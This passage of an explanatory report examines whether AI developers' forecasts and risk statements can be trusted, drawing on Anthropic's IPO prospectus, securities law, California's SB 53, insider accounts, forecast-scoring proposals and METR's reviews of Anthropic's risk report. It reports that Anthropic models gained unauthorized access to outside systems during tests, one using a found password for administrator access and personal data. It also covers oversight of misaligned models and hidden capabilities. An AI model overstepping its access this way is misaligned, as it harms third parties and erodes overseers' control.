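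Part of the fall may be due to changes in the test. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators, added companies such as xAI and Alibaba, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, that didn't submit a report. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but it no longer did so in 2025.

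The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. A forecaster would want most of this information. Companies did publish many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

The index's three groups of indicators cover the resources that go into a company's main model, the model itself and its release, and what happens once people use it. None of them covers predictions. A company could therefore score very high without ever explaining why it expects AGI in a given year, and xAI's low score isn't evidence about how Musk arrives at his dates.

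Indicators for forecasts would be easy to write, since a grader could check whether a company had published a probability, a resolution rule and a record of its past predictions. Companies might well respond by disclosing more. When the index's researchers first asked companies for reports, in 2024, every company they had also graded the year before disclosed something new. Wan and colleagues think the big developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top.

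## What companies say under legal liability and what insiders report

Taking part in a transparency index is voluntary, but a developer that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances and risks. Investors who lose money can sue over misleading statements in it, so outsiders can use a prospectus to test whether a company's forecasts change under this liability.

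Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and 10. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of about 956 million new shares at $83 each, for a total of about $79 billion before fees. At that price, the company is worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

### The prospectus beside the interviews

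*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing cover risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts that section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Length alone proves little, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words to describe its own risks.

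| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10–25% chance | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| AI acting on its own | Within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Jobs | Within one to five years, half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone and 10–20% unemployment | AI "may come with economic disruption", greater than past technologies caused |
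| Powerful AI | Perhaps one to two years away, possibly much longer | Research is accelerating past a safety threshold, judging by expected models |

Amodei gave numbers and dates in public, but Anthropic described similar dangers without either in the prospectus passages that reporters quoted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company acknowledged that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization". Investors could learn from this that some staff are worried, but not how many or how worried they are.

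Anthropic was much more precise about the past. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills, one used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need.

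Mills calls Anthropic's filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger considerably, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. They are using different standards, since the filing is more candid than those of other companies selling shares but vaguer than the chief executive's own statements.

Anthropic was less restrained about AI's benefits. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's belief that AI will speed up medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", including cancer and Alzheimer's. *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) quotes a Reuters report on a September draft, in which Anthropic bet that AI would transform the economy more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet. Lawyers evidently allowed these claims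 with the qualifiers "we believe" and "potentially". In Anthropic's video for investors, Amodei said that "if we do this right" the result could be "an age of miracles".

Anthropic's prospectus describes money and past incidents more precisely than the interviews do, and it is less precise about future capabilities. The company hedges throughout the prospectus but does not scale back its vision of the future.

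### What changed between versions

Changes between versions of a filing can reveal more than any single version. Zinner compared the three versions of Anthropic's paragraph on how fast its research is speeding up. In October, the company warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that it had failed to identify one in the past. On November 10, it announced that it had met its safety threshold and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold.

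Case law is a likely reason for the second version. The federal appeals court for the western states has held that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. Facebook challenged that ruling, and in November 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding it. A lawyer who learned that Anthropic had already missed an acceleration would want the filing to include that fact.

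The law had less effect on the third version, which is about the future. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

### Revenue forecasts

Developers also give investors financial projections, some of which leak. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a compilation of press reports, relays a Wall Street Journal account of what Anthropic expected in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the actual results. In September 2024, the New York Times reported what OpenAI was telling investors about the following year.

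| Projection | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Anthropic's operating profit, same quarter | $559 million | $974 million |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $11.6 billion | About $13 billion |

All three revenue forecasts were too low, whereas the best-known forecasts of AI capabilities were too early. An obvious explanation is that companies forecast low revenue because investors can check the forecast within months and will remember a shortfall. A company raising money also benefits from beating its own projection, so a low revenue forecast could be as self-interested as an early date for AGI.

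But three leaked figures are not a representative sample, and Anthropic's figure covered a quarter that had already begun. On costs, The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had raised its forecast of cash use through 2029 to $115 billion, about $80 billion more than it had previously projected. Anthropic's warning that later quarters might not be profitable soon proved correct. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing contracts and $2 billion of charges for a donation-matching program.

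Anthropic's spending plans are better evidence of its beliefs than its risk factors are. By November 2, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate of $17 billion, it would take 13 years to bring in that much revenue, so Anthropic must expect its revenue to keep growing very fast. But ordinary demand for AI products could use that capacity, so the commitments don't show that Anthropic expects powerful AI in 2027.

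### OpenAI's confidential filing

OpenAI's prospectus can't yet be compared with its executives' statements, because the company filed it confidentially. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) quotes the company's June 8 notice: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." Around the same time, Altman published a much more ambitious statement. Fortune (2026) lists its three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, speed up economic growth and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. These are targets, so they don't commit Altman to a forecast.

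OpenAI had earlier given investors a document resembling a prospectus, which warned that the company relied on Microsoft for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. A proper comparison will probably have to wait until OpenAI lists its shares, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects to happen in 2027.

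### How US securities law treats a forecast

Investors who sue over a company's forecast generally have to show that it was misleading when the company made it, not just that it turned out wrong. What else they must prove depends on where the company made it.

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements because it worried that companies were keeping their expectations to themselves for fear of lawsuits. These are statements about future revenue, plans or performance, and the assumptions behind them. In most federal courts, a public company is protected from investors' lawsuits over such a statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

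Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor, along with companies that don't yet file regular reports with the SEC. The law is therefore strictest when a company first sells shares to the public, which is also when investors have the shortest record to judge it by. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, investors can hold the company liable without proving intent to deceive.

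| Where a developer makes a forecast | Safe harbor? | What investors who sue must show |
|---|---|---|
| Interview or essay, before the company is public | No | It was materially misleading, and the speaker knew this or was reckless |
| Prospectus for a first share sale | No | It was materially misleading |
| Interview or earnings call, once the company is public | Yes | The speaker knew it was false and gave no meaningful warning |

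Anthropic moved into the last row when it became a public company in November 2026. If Amodei now predicts on an earnings call that powerful AI will arrive by a certain year, and adds the usual warnings, Anthropic will have more legal protection than it had for the same prediction in its prospectus.

Companies also have defenses outside the safe harbor. Under a rule that courts developed themselves, specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast. Courts also dismiss claims over "puffery", meaning optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "An age of miracles" is probably puffery, and so is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" when the speaker leaves out the definition. The puffery rule encourages vague, useless forecasts, because a chief executive takes less legal risk by saying the future is bright than by giving a date, a definition and a probability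 that a plaintiff can quote.

US securities law comes closest to requiring companies to publish the methods behind their predictions in a 2015 Supreme Court decision about Omnicare, a pharmacy company. Omnicare had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. Suppose a developer writes that it expects to automate its research by 2028, when its own forecasting team has just concluded that 2035 is more likely. Under the Court's reasoning, investors might have a case even if the chief executive believed the 2028 date.

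### Musk's self-driving forecasts

Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars show how these rules work in practice. In April 2019, he said he was very confident that Tesla would have robotaxis the next year, and he predicted there would be more than a million of them. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in one city in June 2025.

Shareholders sued Tesla over years of statements about its driving software. In September 2024 a federal judge in California, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, dismissed their complaint but allowed them to revise it. She found that the safe harbor covered statements about Tesla's plans and that the shareholders had not adequately shown that other statements were false when Tesla made them. She did not have to decide whether Musk's timelines were reasonable.

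Tesla's customers got further in court than its shareholders with a claim about what its cars already had. Since 2016 the company had told buyers that its new cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. In January 2025, Musk acknowledged that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had paid for the self-driving software. That August, another federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let a large group of buyers sue together, partly over the hardware claim. Unlike the prediction that self-driving was near, which both shareholders and customers had heard, the hardware claim described something an engineer could inspect on the day of sale.

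Under the safe harbor, a company can win even if its forecast was dishonest, as long as its warnings were good enough. Musk's success against the shareholders is therefore not evidence that his forecasts were honest.

### The SEC's cases on false AI claims

The SEC has brought several cases over what it calls "AI washing", or exaggerating a company's use of AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had lied about their use of AI. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in AI that chose investments. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders still required human help.

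In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said that contract workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand and that the rate of automation was effectively zero.

All of these cases are about what a product did at the time, which an investigator can check, for example by counting the orders that needed human help. A forecast of AI progress by 2028 can't be checked this way. To bring a case over such a forecast, the SEC would have to show what the executive believed on the day he made it, which is hard to prove. The safe harbor wouldn't stop the SEC, because it limits only private lawsuits.

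Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions is a statement of fact, so it exposes the company to more legal risk than its statements about curing cancer. That is a reason to give the claim more weight than the same number in an interview, but investors still have to guess what counts as a contribution. The SEC also doesn't check such claims in advance. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

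### Why lawyers' caution doesn't reveal belief

In September, Semafor's business reporters tried to write Anthropic's risk factors in *How do you price the end of the world?* Their opening, "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization", works as a joke because legal prose makes every danger sound alike.

Courts consider a risk's probability together with its size when deciding whether it is important enough to disclose. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that wiped out a $1.5 trillion company is an expected loss of $15 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A careful lawyer would therefore include the danger whether executives put it at 1% or 25%, probably in the same words. The warning in the prospectus is consistent with Amodei's estimate and with a far lower one.

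Lawyers also have a reason to avoid numbers. Before the listing, the trade website The State of AI described Anthropic's dilemma. If the company described the risk as its staff do, it would give plaintiffs and hostile senators a written admission that its main product might be catastrophically dangerous. If it played down the risk, it would contradict the extinction estimate that Evan Hubinger had already made public. Anthropic avoided both problems by describing the danger without giving a probability.

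Liability can also affect the interviews. A company preparing to sell shares may not use publicity outside its prospectus to build demand, so its lawyers usually tell executives to be careful about what they say for months beforehand. This might explain some of the softer talk about jobs in the spring of 2026, although Amodei still warned about the swarm of agents six weeks before the filing. Fortune's Nolan lists Amodei's reputation among the risks that stood out in the prospectus, so the lawyers seem to have thought his public profile could cost shareholders money.

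Anyone using legal documents as evidence of belief should therefore look for contradictions with public statements and ignore differences in tone. If Anthropic had told investors that it expected no large effect on employment, readers would have had good reason to doubt Amodei's warning. Instead, it told them that disruption may come and may be larger than before, which is consistent with his forecast and with many milder ones.

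### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to deal directly with what developers say about the dangers of their most advanced models. It bans them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

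The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The law doesn't cover a forecast of 20% unemployment or a predicted date for AGI.

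Developers have a defense only if a statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that a model was harmless, but had ignored his own safety team's tests, would meet only the good-faith condition. The law is stricter in this respect than the safe harbor, which can protect a public company from liability for an unreasonable forecast that it sincerely believed.

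The ban's wording covers exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance. In principle, the attorney general could ask a company to justify a public claim that its model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but an executive could answer that nobody knows the right number and that many experts give similar ones. The ban is more useful against false statements about the present, such as a developer's claim that a model passed a test it failed.

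### The Federal Trade Commission and Public Citizen

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive claims without proving intent. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

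A subpoena could produce useful evidence because executives would have to answer under oath and hand over records that outsiders never see, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing. If the FTC asked what a company knew about a safety incident when it described its safeguards to customers, the answer could show that its public claims differed from what it knew privately. The reported demands don't cover predictions about AGI or jobs.

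On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

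Plaintiffs can generally use a company leader's own words against the company in court, which makes warnings attractive evidence. But they prove only part of what Public Citizen needs. If Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%, his statement is good evidence that he considers the danger serious. Because he has not shown how he got the number, it is weak evidence that the danger is that large, and a court would still need evidence about the models.

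The suit also weakens the theory that warnings are free advertising. A company that expected its warnings to be used against it in a lawsuit would have a reason to stop giving them. If developers' leaders talk less about catastrophe in 2027, outsiders won't know whether they have become less worried or are following legal advice.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Insiders can sometimes report what legal documents leave out. In December 2025, Wired cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy. They said the company preferred to publish favorable findings, and that the change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team.

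One of them was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025 and later joined METR. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. After he left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the concerns in an internal memo that Wired obtained. Kwon wrote that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world as well as studying it, the company should also "build the solutions" to the problems it raises.

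OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the team's rigorous work helped the public understand the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause. The company also pointed out that it had hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and widened the scope of the research.

Kwon's memo is the strongest evidence in the story, because nobody disputes that he wrote it. He didn't order anyone to hide anything. But a company that wants a solution to accompany each problem will publish bad news more slowly than good news, which needs no solution. Researchers could see this delay as suppression even if managers sincerely believed they were being responsible.

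The four anonymous sources are harder to assess. Readers can't tell whether they described four separate incidents or all heard about the same rejected paper from one colleague, though Wired's editors presumably know. Former employees can have grievances, and current ones may have seen only part of a decision.

Some named former employees have described related problems. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and wrote that it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him, though he said some limits on publication are reasonable at a company. Zoë Hitzig, who had worked with Cunningham on a large study of how people use ChatGPT, resigned in February 2026 and explained in the New York Times that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Her complaint therefore does not confirm Wired's account of the economic research.

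OpenAI's publications offer some evidence on both sides. In September 2025, the month Cunningham left, it released GDPval, a test of AI on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Experts judged the best model's work to be as good as a professional's or better on just under half of the tasks. OpenAI was willing to publish this even though it could easily alarm workers and the best model was Anthropic's. Its following report, on AI in business, was much closer to marketing. In that December report, OpenAI announced that workers at its corporate customers credited AI with saving them 40 to 60 minutes a day. This was based on a survey, and such self-reports can be unreliable, as when METR's programmers misjudged their own speed.

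Published papers can't settle the question, because the accusation is about unpublished ones. Suppose a team completes ten studies with encouraging results and ten with worrying results, and the company publishes nine of the encouraging studies and three of the worrying ones. Three-quarters of the published studies will be encouraging, even if every one is accurate. To detect this selection, an outsider would need a list of everything the team proposed or finished, with the reason for each rejection. Cunningham and his colleagues could recall parts of that list, but only OpenAI could supply all of it.

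### Internal documents from Musk v. Altman

Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders, accusing them of abandoning their promise to run it as a nonprofit. The case went to trial in 2026. Such lawsuits force companies to hand over private messages, which can show what people believed at the time without relying on anyone's memory.

The best-known example is a set of private notes by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2017, while the founders were arguing over control of the organization, he wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they turned it into a for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI responded that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively. Even read unfavorably, the notes show that Brockman was worried about lying but don't prove that he lied. They also concern a plan for the company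 rather than a prediction about AI.

In a December 2018 email that OpenAI later published in response to his claims, Elon Musk told its leaders that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google and its subsidiary DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%." This forecast is more precise than almost anything developers tell the public. But it can't be scored, because OpenAI did change dramatically, creating a for-profit arm in 2019 and taking $1 billion from Microsoft the same year.

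Private statements like this email are not necessarily pure belief either, because people exaggerate to colleagues as well as to investors. Musk had earlier tried and failed to gain control of OpenAI, and he was urging its leaders to find billions of dollars a year.

Testimony is best for establishing events, such as whether a manager blocked a paper or whether an executive saw a safety report before he described the model as safe. A former employee's opinion that AGI is near or far is another forecast, and leaving the company doesn't make it more accurate. To show that a developer was dishonest about a date for AGI, an insider would need something like an internal forecast from the same month that gave a much later date, and evidence that whoever gave the public date had read it.

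## Ways to make company forecasts more reliable

Lawsuits and former employees sometimes expose a dishonest forecast, but usually long after people have acted on it. People in medicine, finance and environmental regulation have tried to get better information up front from experts with conflicts of interest, and researchers have measured how well some of these attempts worked.

### Disclosing the interest

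A developer could attach a short note to every forecast explaining what it stands to gain. In its March 2025 letter, Anthropic could have noted that its requests for power plants and chip controls would be more persuasive if officials expected powerful AI soon. An executive could add the rough value of his shares and say whether his company was about to raise money. Such a note takes little effort to write, but it can make the forecasts worse.

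In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effects of disclosing a conflict of interest. Students guessed the value of the coins in a jar they had seen briefly from a distance, with advice from another student who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and only some of the people they advised knew this.

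| How the adviser earned more | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Disclosure led advisers to inflate their advice by another $4. The guessers became more suspicious and subtracted about $6 from the advice instead of $3.40, but this wasn't enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

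In 2014, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein reported experiments in which advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A chief executive can't avoid such a conflict, but a company's forecasting staff could, by taking salaries without shares.

Readers may also discount a forecast too much when a developer discloses its conflicts of interest. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied who had funded them. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when its manufacturer had paid for the trial, and they discounted rigorous trials as well as weak ones. A developer with a good forecast could reasonably complain that disclosure would hurt it as much as it would hurt a developer with a bad one. It could limit the damage by also publishing its method, so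 that readers can judge the method as well as the developer's motives.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is more useful when the audience doesn't already know about it, as when a developer secretly funds a test of its own models. A note that Amodei runs an AI company would add little, because most readers already know that.

### Registering forecasts in advance

Researchers running a drug trial measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on each of 20 unrelated measures, it has a 64% chance of appearing to help on at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). So a researcher who chooses the main measure after seeing the results can often report a success. To prevent this, US authorities began requiring researchers to enter their trials in a public registry, where they name the main measure beforehand.

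Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration began, found a significant benefit on the main measure (57%), compared with two of the 25 published afterward (8%).

Registration may not be the only reason the success rate fell after 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so a new treatment had to improve on better results. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. But about half of the later trials found a significant benefit on some measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main measure afterward, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

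Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used much smaller models to predict its success rate on programming problems, according to the company's 2023 technical report. The predictions were close for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI recorded the predictions internally and published them later, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had made others that failed.

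A developer worried about trade secrets could register a sealed forecast by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a document. When the developer later releases the forecast, anyone can run the program on it to confirm that the text hasn't changed. But a developer could seal ten different forecasts and release only the one that came true. If the forecasts are independent and each has a 20% chance of coming true, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. An outside registrar would therefore have to count the sealed forecasts and publish any that the developer failed to release on time.

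Somebody also has to compare the result with the registration. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned. In the other 58, the researchers had dropped some outcomes or added new ones without saying so. A registry of AI forecasts would need someone to do similar checks and a permanent budget to pay them.

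### Separating forecasters from sales

Stock analysts once worked closely with the bankers whose clients they rated, and investigators found emails in which analysts privately ridiculed stocks they were recommending. In April 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to a settlement of about $1.4 billion. The banks could no longer base analysts' pay on banking business or bring analysts along to win new clients, and for five years they had to give customers research from independent firms.

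Ohad Kadan and colleagues (2009) found that after the reforms, analysts whose bank did business with a company were no longer more likely than other analysts to recommend buying its shares, although they remained reluctant to recommend selling.

The stock market crash could explain some of this, since it had discredited optimism. Shane Corwin and colleagues (2017) therefore compared banks that had signed the settlement with banks that hadn't. They found that favoritism fell substantially at the banks that signed, but found no comparable improvement at the others, which had been through the same crash.

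But Kadan and colleagues found that investors learned less from recommendations overall after the reforms. Banking fees had helped pay for research, and banks had less reason to fund it once it could no longer bring in clients.

An AI developer could pay its forecasters a fixed salary and let them publish without permission from anyone who deals with investors or lobbies the government. That would have addressed Cunningham's complaint that OpenAI's economists were drifting toward advocacy. But chief executives make the best-known forecasts, and no such arrangement can separate them from sales. The company could still publish its forecasting team's predicted dates next to the chief executive's, so that the chief executive would have to explain any difference.

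Managers might close a team that kept embarrassing them. Any internal critic faces this risk, but closing a team that publishes every quarter would at least be hard to hide.

### Forecasts that outsiders can score

Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt asked Anthropic for forecasts covering the next 3 to 12 months, with fairly clear resolution criteria. He suggested predicting which software tasks AI would be able to do by itself and how much it would speed up the company's engineers. He thought these intermediate forecasts were especially important because Anthropic expected AI to transform the world within 16 months.

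Amodei's March 2025 forecast about code shows how little work this would take. He could have split it into three forecasts with the same rule:

*During the 30 days before the deadline, Claude wrote at least the stated share of the lines that Anthropic merged into code its employees share. Training data and automatically generated files don't count. An outside firm checks 1,000 randomly chosen lines. If Anthropic doesn't publish the result within 60 days, the forecast fails.*

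A sample of 1,000 lines would give the share to within about two percentage points. Without the last sentence, a company could avoid a bad score by saying nothing.

The table gives a Brier score (lower is better) for each forecast under two outcomes. If progress is fast, Claude reaches 90% in July 2025 and 99% by March 2026. If it is slow, Claude misses all three deadlines, which is close to what happened. The 65% comes from Greenblatt's reading of Amodei, the 35% from assuming that Amodei's uncertainty was symmetrical, and the 40% from a guess at what he meant when he said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code after a year.

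| Forecast | Probability | Score if progress is fast | Score if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of lines by June 10, 2025 | 35% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 90% of lines by September 10, 2025 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 99% of lines by March 10, 2026 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Both averages are slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 50% each time. So Amodei could have made a bold forecast, missed every deadline and still scored respectably, as long as he had stated his doubts. If he had said 95% for the second and third forecasts to impress investors, his average in the slow case would have been 0.64. A skeptic who gave the three forecasts 10%, 20% and 10% would have averaged 0.02 if progress was slow and 0.49 if it was fast.

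Three forecasts are still a small test, and these three would tend to be wrong together. A developer often has to choose between a question that is easy to settle, such as the share of code, and one that matters more, so there is reason to ask several of each.

Weather forecasting suggests that publishing probabilities lets outsiders measure a forecaster's bias but doesn't necessarily remove it. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver contrasts the US National Weather Service, whose rain forecasts are well calibrated, with The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, so the channel had a reason to exaggerate. Weather forecasters get a result every day, whereas AI developers might get one every few months, so their bias would take longer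 to measure.

#### Bets

A public bet also requires both sides to agree on how to decide who won. In 2022, the AI researcher Gary Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029 and proposed five tests to settle it, but Musk didn't take the bet.

The sums staked on public bets are too small to change a company's incentives. If a bold forecast raised Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation by 0.01%, shareholders would gain $150 million. Bets are more useful between researchers, for whom the money matters, but even a token bet between executives would produce a written rule for deciding who was right.

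#### Punishing people who forecast

Greenblatt worried that scoring Amodei's forecast would discourage other executives from making specific predictions. He promised to make a special effort to praise chief executives who made meaningful short-term predictions. That may not be enough, since a failed forecast can lead to news stories that a rival avoids by predicting nothing.

An organization could send every developer the same ten questions each year and publish the answers, leaving a blank next to the name of any company that refused. Using the same questions would also stop developers from improving their average scores by choosing easy ones. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect about 0.05 on events that are 95% likely and 0.25 on events that are 50% likely, so developers' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions.

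### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A developer's claim that its models are safe is also a forecast, because it concerns harm that has not happened yet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divided its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they hide from testers. The report included Claude's own review of the assessment, but Anthropic also asked METR for one.

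In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with most of its reasons. They thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

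If Anthropic's models are safe because they are weak, that reassurance will stop being valid as they improve, but it might last longer if they are safe because Anthropic knows how to control them. Readers who see only the words "risk is low" can't tell which reason applies.

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Readers of the public version couldn't have discovered this. But the three reviewers had no access to staff or data, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

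An earlier review seems to have had some effect on what Anthropic published. In February, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. By May, METR had reviewed two versions of the report and expected Anthropic to revise the public one.

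The terms have since become more favorable to the reviewers. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. According to the article's headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact the assessment that METR published in November, but METR had the right to disclose whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

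#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. According to Gyges, an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared outside evaluators with government supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

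METR depends on Anthropic for access, but it has still publicly criticized the company's reasoning several times in 2026. Each time, though, it agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic could keep releasing models. METR's independence will be tested harder when it thinks a model is dangerous and Anthropic wants to release it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that companies' statements about risk are usually too imprecise for anyone to verify, so evaluators should produce their own evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgment. They could also tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one.

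METR's heavily redacted November assessment fell short of that standard. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out to protect companies' secrets. Companies may overlook that publishing evidence also helps competitors learn about each other's work. She notes that they rarely share safety methods privately, so they rely mostly on what is public.

### RAND's proposals

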